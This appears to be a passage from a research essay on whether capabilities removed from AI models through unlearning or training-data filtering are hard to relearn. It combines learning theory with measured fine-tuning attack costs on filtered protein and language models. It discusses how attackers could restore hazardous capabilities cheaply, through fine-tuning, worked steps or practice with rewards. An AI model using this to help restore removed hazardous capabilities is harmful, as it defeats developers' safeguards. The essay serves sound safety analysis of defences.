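The attacker doesn't need to choose each input individually. Training a model on a different input distribution from the one it will be tested on usually hurts it, as when a pedestrian detector for New York learns from Californian images, but the right change of distribution can make some intractable learning problems tractable. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect. Only the training inputs change, while the target function stays the same and the model still has to do well on the original inputs.

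Parities, for example, become easier to learn when the input bits are biased. If the bits are written as signs, with $+1$ for a zero, and each is $+1$ with probability 95% instead of 50%, each bit has an average of 0.9. For a parity on $k$ bits, the average of the label times a relevant bit is $0.9^{k-1}$, because that bit cancels from the product. For an irrelevant bit it is $0.9^{k+1}$. With 10 hidden bits these averages are 0.39 and 0.31, and about 18,000 examples are enough to identify which of the 1,000 input bits are relevant. On uniform inputs both averages are zero, and the single neuron that learned from majority votes would have needed on the order of $10^{27}$ examples. Once the learner knows which bits are relevant, it can label uniform inputs too.

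Medvedev and colleagues prove that this kind of shift makes every parity efficiently learnable, even with noisy labels. Half of their training inputs are uniformly random, and in the other half nearly all bits are $+1$. This distribution doesn't depend on the hidden subset, so an attacker could set it up without knowing that subset. They also prove a version of this result for gradient descent on a standard network trained one layer at a time. In experiments, ordinary gradient descent on a two-layer network learned even dense parities from such data.

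The most general theorem of Medvedev and colleagues shows that gradient descent on a certain network can efficiently learn any function that a small circuit can compute, if the training distribution may depend on the function. This is less useful than it sounds, because the proof relies on encoding a description of the function in the training inputs, which the network reads without using the labels. Medvedev and colleagues call this a form of "cheating" and point out that the network is highly non-standard, built like the imitation networks of Abbe and Sandon.

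It is an open question whether the same is true of standard networks with standard starting weights. Srebro, who co-wrote the paper, leaned towards yes in a talk, *Is A Good Input Distribution All You Need?*, suggesting in its abstract that "perhaps all functions are easy". Medvedev and colleagues also conjecture that a single well-chosen mixture can replace a curriculum. Experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues support this for parities and running totals.

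### Functions with a key

The conjecture that "all functions are easy" threatens pseudorandom functions (PRFs) less than it might seem to, because if PRFs exist, it can be true only when the training inputs depend on the key. Suppose a training distribution made a PRF learnable, and anyone could draw inputs from it efficiently without the key. The learner could then be turned into a tester that distinguishes the PRF from a random function, which the definition of a PRF rules out.

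The same applies to worked steps. Tsilivis and colleagues note that hints like theirs exist for any computable function, since the gate values in a circuit that computes the function can serve as hints. For AES with a 128-bit key, the first operation adds the key to the input block without carrying. An attacker who sees the input and the result of that operation can recover the whole key from a single example by subtracting the input from the result.

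The tree construction of Goldreich and colleagues is almost as quick to learn from worked examples. A worked example for any input that begins with 0 shows the string $G_0(s)$, which the first step produces. Anyone who has that string can compute the function on every input that begins with 0, or half of all inputs. A second worked example, for an input that begins with 1, lets them compute the other half.

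These leaks would make the function easy to learn, but only somebody with the key can produce the steps. An attacker who has that person's help could ask for the 16-byte key instead. No published method learns a standard PRF from data that can be made without the key, and a method that did would break the PRF.

| What the attacker has | Noisy dense parity | Pseudorandom function |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs and final answers | no known efficient method | infeasible |
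| Answers for chosen inputs | easy | infeasible |
| Answers and worked steps | easy | easy, but the steps require the key |

The last column assumes that PRFs exist.

Running parities also depend on a secret, because whoever writes them down has to know the hidden subset. The experiments with hints therefore start from a teacher who already has the answer, and they don't show that an attacker without it can produce helpful steps. Reinforcement learning without partial credit comes closest to that attacker's situation, and it does very badly on parities.

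### Who can supply the steps

Teachers have already published worked steps for many ordinary skills. Textbooks on long multiplication, for example, print the intermediate lines. Tsilivis and colleagues recount that Deng and colleagues (2024) taught transformers to multiply by first showing the steps and then gradually removing them, when training on the answers alone had looked hopeless. An attacker can train a model on published steps without understanding them.

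Published explanations are rarely ordered like a curriculum, but they may not need to be. Tsilivis and colleagues remark that natural data mix long explanations with short ones, and their experiments suggest that such a mixture can itself make a hard task learnable. The evidence is limited because they trained on artificial data and told the model how long each answer would be.

Writing new steps for a task that has none takes more work. Gatmiry and colleagues note that designing a reliable format for intermediate steps can require substantial effort and expertise, so they looked for a method that needs only answers. An attacker who lacks the expertise could have another model write the solutions, if that model still has the capability and shows its reasoning. If its weights are also public, the attacker can use that model directly and has no reason to restore the capability in the first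 one.

The attacker's own model could also supply the steps, but only if it sometimes succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training with rewards alone restored most of a locked model's coding ability, but failed when the model almost never answered correctly. A model that has completely lost a capability might at first succeed too rarely for rewards to work. The attacker could get around this by starting with easier problems that the model sometimes solves.

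Even incomplete explanations are dangerous for the defender. If the function is the parity of 10 hidden bits out of 1,000, the attacker's examples might show only one of the nine intermediate results, the running parity after the fifth hidden bit. The attacker can then search for two parities of five bits separately, with about $8\times10^{12}$ candidates each. A machine that tests a trillion candidates per second would need about 16 seconds for both, compared with over 8,000 years for the full parity, so the defender would no longer have a useful bound.

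The parity bound therefore holds only if the attacker never sees a useful intermediate result, receives partial credit, or gets labels for chosen or suitably skewed inputs. If the parity is dense and noisy, the attacker must also be unable to correct the labels. A developer can keep such material out of its own training set, as O'Brien and colleagues did with dangerous documents, but the originals remain on the web and in libraries. A developer can protect a PRF alone by withholding the key and all intermediate values, whereas protecting an ordinary skill in the same way would require everyone who has the skill to stop teaching it.

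## Whether realistic hazardous capabilities resemble hard functions

Neural networks can represent functions that gradient descent can't learn in a reasonable time, yet they learn most practical tasks well. Furman and colleagues infer that practical tasks must have some structure that the hardest functions lack. If hazardous capabilities also have this structure, the third premise is false, and an attacker may be able to relearn them with far fewer resources than training a new model would take. Four arguments suggest that hazardous capabilities do have this structure, though none is conclusive alone.

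### Skills that a network has already learned

When a developer unlearns a capability, the model has already learned it once by gradient descent. An attacker with similar data needs at most as much compute as that training run used to learn the capability, because they can discard the released weights and repeat the run if those weights are a bad starting point.

For small models this limit is low. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume that an hour on an Nvidia H100 processor costs 4 USD and provides about $1.2\times10^{18}$ useful operations. At this rate, training one of the models of O'Brien and colleagues from scratch would cost about 77,000 USD. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning attack on the same model costs about 50 USD. The best possible defence could therefore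 make relearning about 1,500 times as expensive, which is close to the factor of 1,800 from the token counts but far too little for a security level like that of AES.

In principle, this argument doesn't apply to capabilities whose training data was filtered out, because the released model never learned them. But it still applies if anyone has trained another network on the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues did for comparison, because that training run puts an upper bound on the computation needed to learn the capability. If no network has ever acquired a capability, no training run provides such a bound.

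The original training may also be expensive enough to deter most attackers. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would cost about 330 million USD at the same price, and a defence that forced attackers to repeat even a tenth of that run would be very valuable. Such a defence would require far less than exponential hardness, but the developer would need that hardness for the actual capability rather than an artificial function.

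### One fixed target

Most hardness theorems are about a random function from a class, but a developer removes a specific hazardous skill, and the attacker usually knows a lot about it. For example, someone who wants to restore a model's Spanish can buy a grammar book, and each rule in it excludes a vast number of possible languages before training starts.

Still, some fixed functions are hard for particular networks, such as the full parity in the theorems of Shoshani and Shamir. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) gives an example with nothing hidden in it, where the target is the sum modulo 8 of $d$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$.

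The proof uses a symmetry of the learner. In a fully connected network with random Gaussian starting weights, each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so reversing the sign of an input doesn't change how well the network learns. If the network can learn the plain sum, it can also learn the sum with any subset of the inputs reversed, without being told which ones. There are $2^d$ such subsets, so the network can learn the plain sum only if it can learn all $2^d$ of the resulting functions.

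Each function in that class contains a hidden parity. Let $A$ be the number of $-1$s in the input, $B$ the number of secretly reversed positions, and $C$ the number of positions that belong to both groups. After the reversal, the sum is

$$d - 2A - 2B + 4C .$$

The learner knows $d$ and $A$, and can try each of the four possible remainders of $2B$ modulo 8. The remaining term, $4C$, has remainder 4 if $C$ is odd and 0 if it is even, so it gives the parity of the input on the reversed positions. Abbe and Boix-Adserà add random noise to the labels, so a network that learned the sum from these noisy labels would also solve the problem of learning parity with noise.

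This shows that a fixed target can be hard to learn, but this target is useless to a defender. Anyone who can describe the function in a sentence can write a program for it, and a network initialized to compute it would have zero loss before any training. Pretraining also destroys the symmetry, because weights adapted to text no longer treat an input and its opposite alike. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who fine-tunes a released language model.

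### Skills with useful parts

A learner who knows half the vocabulary of Spanish understands more than one who knows none, but a learner who knows half the bits of a parity predicts no better than chance. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, made this difference precise. With the inputs again written as signs, compare two functions of the same four bits:

$$x_1x_2x_3x_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 .$$

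The first is a parity and the second is a staircase function. Both contain the same four-bit product, and both have the same number of candidates when counting all choices of bits in a fixed order. A learner who has found three of the parity's four bits can't explain any of the variation in its output. In the staircase, the four terms are uncorrelated and each accounts for a quarter of the variation, so a learner who has found only $x_1$ can explain 25% of it, and one who has found $x_1$ and $x_2$ can explain half.

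Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network, with identical settings, on a staircase function and a parity function that each depended on 10 of 30 input bits. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up its terms in order from shortest to longest, but made no progress on the parity. They compare learning the staircase to learning to recognize a car by first learning to recognize doors and wheels.

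A function written as a weighted sum of products of bits has the staircase property if, for every product of two or more bits, the sum also includes a product with exactly one of those bits removed. The coefficients must also be neither too small nor too large. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network with randomly chosen connections can efficiently learn any such function with a moderate number of products, as long as the network is trained one layer at a time.

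In most functions, the terms build up less evenly than in a staircase. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with leap complexity. A function's leap is the largest number of new bits that any term introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that an ordinary network with $d$ inputs needs about $d^{\,\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ training steps, each with one fresh example. The table applies this formula to functions with 10 relevant bits out of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

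| Target function | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 10 bits | 10 | $10^{27}$ |
| The same parity plus the parity of the first 5 bits | 5 | $10^{12}$ |
| Full staircase with 10 terms | 1 | $10^{3}$ |

A single intermediate term reduces the work by a factor of $10^{15}$. Teachers who write supervised examples add the intermediate results to the answer, but here the answer already contains them, so the attacker doesn't need to ask anyone for the steps.

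The 2023 paper proves a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks, Gaussian inputs and a modified form of SGD. In an experiment with 100 input bits, the target had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found the next term. This function has a leap of 5, which corresponds to about $10^8$ steps, whereas a parity of 14 bits alone would take about $10^{26}$.

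*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) considers the distribution of the inputs as well as the function. It studies tree-shaped circuits, where each gate combines two signals into one. Local correlation means that the output of every gate that matters predicts the final label noticeably better than the overall balance of labels does. When this holds and the input bits are independent, a network trained layer by layer learns the circuit efficiently. Without local correlation, gradient-based training fails.

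When input bits are biased, even a parity has local correlation, which is why the skewed data of Medvedev and colleagues helped. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained a small network on a parity of 5 bits out of 128. It failed completely when each bit was 1 with probability 0.5, but learned the parity perfectly when the probability was 0.6. At that bias, the correlation between a relevant bit and the label is only $0.2^4 = 0.0016$. Real-world inputs are rarely as balanced as the parity theorems assume, so an attacker may get this much help without choosing the data.

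Training on text gives partial credit too. The loss scores a language model on every word, so a model that has learned only the first half of a bread recipe predicts that half better than one that has learned none of it. Most skills that people write about therefore look more like staircases than parities. This is a judgement, because leap complexity is defined only for functions of independent random inputs, and nobody knows how to compute it for a skill like baking bread.

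A defender can answer that some skills may include a large leap, where several unfamiliar things have to be right at once before anything improves. A combination lock is like this, because getting two of its three numbers right opens it no further than getting none right. Abbe and colleagues (2021) discuss a similar case, the truncated staircase, which lacks the short terms at the bottom. They conjecture that ordinary networks can't learn it by gradient descent if enough terms are missing.

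But one version of the truncated staircase, whose longest term contains all $n$ input bits, is easy for a different algorithm. A learner that uses statistical queries can start from the full parity, which is always present, and test which bit to drop next. This takes at most $n$ tests per term, or about 500,000 in total for 1,000 bits. Like Gaussian elimination, this method defeats a safeguard that relies on the weakness of gradient descent. An attacker who uses gradient descent can instead add training examples that teach the missing short terms. So the developer would have to find a skill with a large leap and also make sure that no textbook teaches the intermediate steps.

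### Features shared with permitted skills

Released models are meant to be useful, so they keep many abilities that are closely related to the hazardous one. If a hazardous skill depends on ten hidden bits and a permitted skill depends on the parity of nine of them, a model that keeps the permitted skill gives the attacker a head start, as the unit that computed part of a parity did. The developer could prevent this only by removing the permitted skill too.

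Experiments with filtered training data have begun to show how much real capabilities overlap. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from language models while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and removed from the training data either whole documents or only the tokens that a classifier had marked as medical.

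Both filters worked better on larger models. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two sets of medical examination questions, filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss on biology and other subjects. A more sensitive test, which measured how well the models predicted research articles, showed some damage to biology. Token filtering caused less of this damage than document filtering for the same effect on medicine.

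So neighbouring subjects can be separated surprisingly well. One reason to filter single tokens is that models can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar separation in protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. For the largest model, excluding these proteins lowered the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it practically unchanged on others. About three quarters of the loss in predicting viral sequences came from a single family of viruses, the one that the unfiltered models predicted best.

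The same experiment shows how much the filtered models learned about viruses from other proteins. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered models improved by 0.071, or 36% as much, although they were trained on no viral proteins. An attacker gets this part of the capability without any further training.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the rest. The table shows how much computation, in units of $10^{18}$ operations, the filtered models needed to match unfiltered models of the same size. It gives ranges because Maiwald and colleagues tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning.

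| Parameters | Predicting viral sequences | Predicting effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive attack in the table costs between 47 and 79 USD. It used less than 0.5% of the operations needed to train that model from scratch, which number about $5.7\times10^{21}$ by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. It caused little damage elsewhere. In the models with 650 million parameters, fine-tuning raised the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.026, while closing a gap of about 0.4 on viral ones.

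Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, is another natural test, because its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) compares the model before and after fine-tuning on the missing sequences. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and colleagues showed in 2025 that such fine-tuning improves some of the relevant abilities. But there is no unfiltered Evo 2, so nobody can tell how much ability the filtering removed.

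Casper and colleagues also report that Wallace and colleagues found one implementation of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that filtering can build durable safeguards when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or narrow scientific topics. A plausible reason is that restoring a tendency takes very little information, and a narrow topic relies mostly on knowledge the model still has. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities that are closely tied to beneficial ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

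The fourth argument therefore holds for some capabilities and fails for others. Where it fails, the developer can remove a subject cleanly, but that isn't evidence that the subject is hard to learn. Knowledge of viral proteins, for example, separated well from the rest but still took little training to relearn.

### Facts, procedures and open-ended search

Capabilities also differ in what an attacker lacks, which for plain facts is data. Suppose a warehouse stocks 10,000 products and gives each a random six-digit code. No amount of computation helps someone guess a code they haven't seen, because the other 9,999 contain no information about it. A model can't give the codes without the table, which holds about 25 kilobytes of information.

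Once the attacker has the table, however, they can easily fine-tune the model to memorize the codes or paste them into the prompt. The lower bounds for learning don't apply, since the model doesn't have to predict any code missing from the table.

If the warehouse had instead computed each code by encrypting the product number with AES and shortening the result to six digits, seven products and their codes would almost certainly determine the 128-bit key, and with it the entire table, but nobody could find the key. The two warehouses look the same to an attacker who has a few codes and wants the rest, even though the obstacle is missing data in the first and computation in the second. Facts about the world are mostly like the codes in the first warehouse. A street address, for example, isn't the output of a cipher, and people find it by looking it up.

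Filtering may have some lasting value because looking things up can take skill. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find answers on the web better than laypeople do, and that the same may be true of models that know a field. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this in large models.

Procedures with many steps are harder to classify, because the obstacle depends on what information the attacker has. If published instructions exist, as they do for repairing a bicycle, neither data nor computation is much of an obstacle, because each step is easy to learn from the text. If experts perform the steps but have never written them down, the attacker lacks data and has to hire somebody or experiment. Computation becomes the obstacle only when the attacker has many examples of inputs and results but no explanation of the steps in between. Long multiplication would be such a case for transformers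 if textbooks didn't print the steps.

A developer can't always stop a model from assembling a procedure by itself. If the procedure consists of permitted steps in an unusual order, a training-data filter has little to remove. Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes such a filter.

In open-ended search, the solver has to find something it hasn't been given, such as a school timetable without clashes. A timetable can be checked quickly but may take very long to find. This difficulty affects every solver alike, including the model before the developer removed anything, so it gives the released model no specific protection. The developer can remove the skill of searching well, such as a sense of which classes to place first.

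An attacker can restore a model's skill at timetabling by letting it practise. The model proposes timetables, a short program checks them, and training reinforces the good ones. Chess programs that learn by playing against themselves get their data in the same way. The obstacle is then computation, because failed attempts use it too, and a model that almost never succeeds needs the most. If checking an attempt requires a physical experiment, the attacker also lacks data.

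Computational hardness is therefore most plausible for search, but nobody has proved a lower bound on how much training any search skill requires.

### What a proved factor of 100 would be worth

Most theorems about hard learning are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the resources needed for learning grow as the problem gets larger. A developer needs a concrete bound for a particular model, capability and class of attackers. Asymptotic bounds such as those of Daniely and Vardi can guarantee almost nothing at a given size. The conjecture about leaps is similarly limited because it leaves out constants and describes what happens when the number of inputs grows while the number of relevant bits stays the same.

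A concrete bound could be useful even if it isn't exponential. Suppose a developer could prove that relearning a real capability costs 100 times as much as it does today. For the model of O'Brien and colleagues, the cost would rise from 50 to 5,000 USD, which many individuals could still afford. For a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations, an attack that used the same share of the training computation would cost about 220,000 USD. A hundredfold increase would bring that to 22 million USD, which almost no one except states and large companies could afford. An exponential bound on AES with a deleted key would not raise either cost, because the attacker never has to compute AES.

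(It is uncertain whether the share stays the same as models grow. In the experiments of Maiwald and colleagues, larger models needed a larger fraction of their original training tokens to recover the ability to predict viral sequences. They note that this contradicts a finding by Rathi and Radford.)

No such bound appears to exist for any realistic capability, even for a factor of 2. The known factors are all measurements. Sakamoto and colleagues measured a factor of 6.4 for their lock against the attacks they tried. The factor of 7,000 for token filtering describes how little medicine the model learned from filtered data, not how well it resists an attacker, who would train it on medical text. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on such text, the models were about ten times as resistant as one treated with a leading unlearning method.

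Proving a factor of 100 against every possible algorithm is far beyond present mathematics. Complexity theorists haven't proved that any explicit problem whose solutions are quick to check needs a circuit with more than a few gates per input bit. A bound for one family of attacks, such as gradient descent from the released weights, might be easier to prove, but it wouldn't cover other methods.

Cryptographers get around this by assuming concrete numbers, such as about $2^{128}$ operations to break AES, based on a long record of failed attacks. A developer could likewise assume that relearning a certain capability costs at least some number of dollars. That assumption would need a similar record to be believable, but most published attacks on removed capabilities have succeeded.
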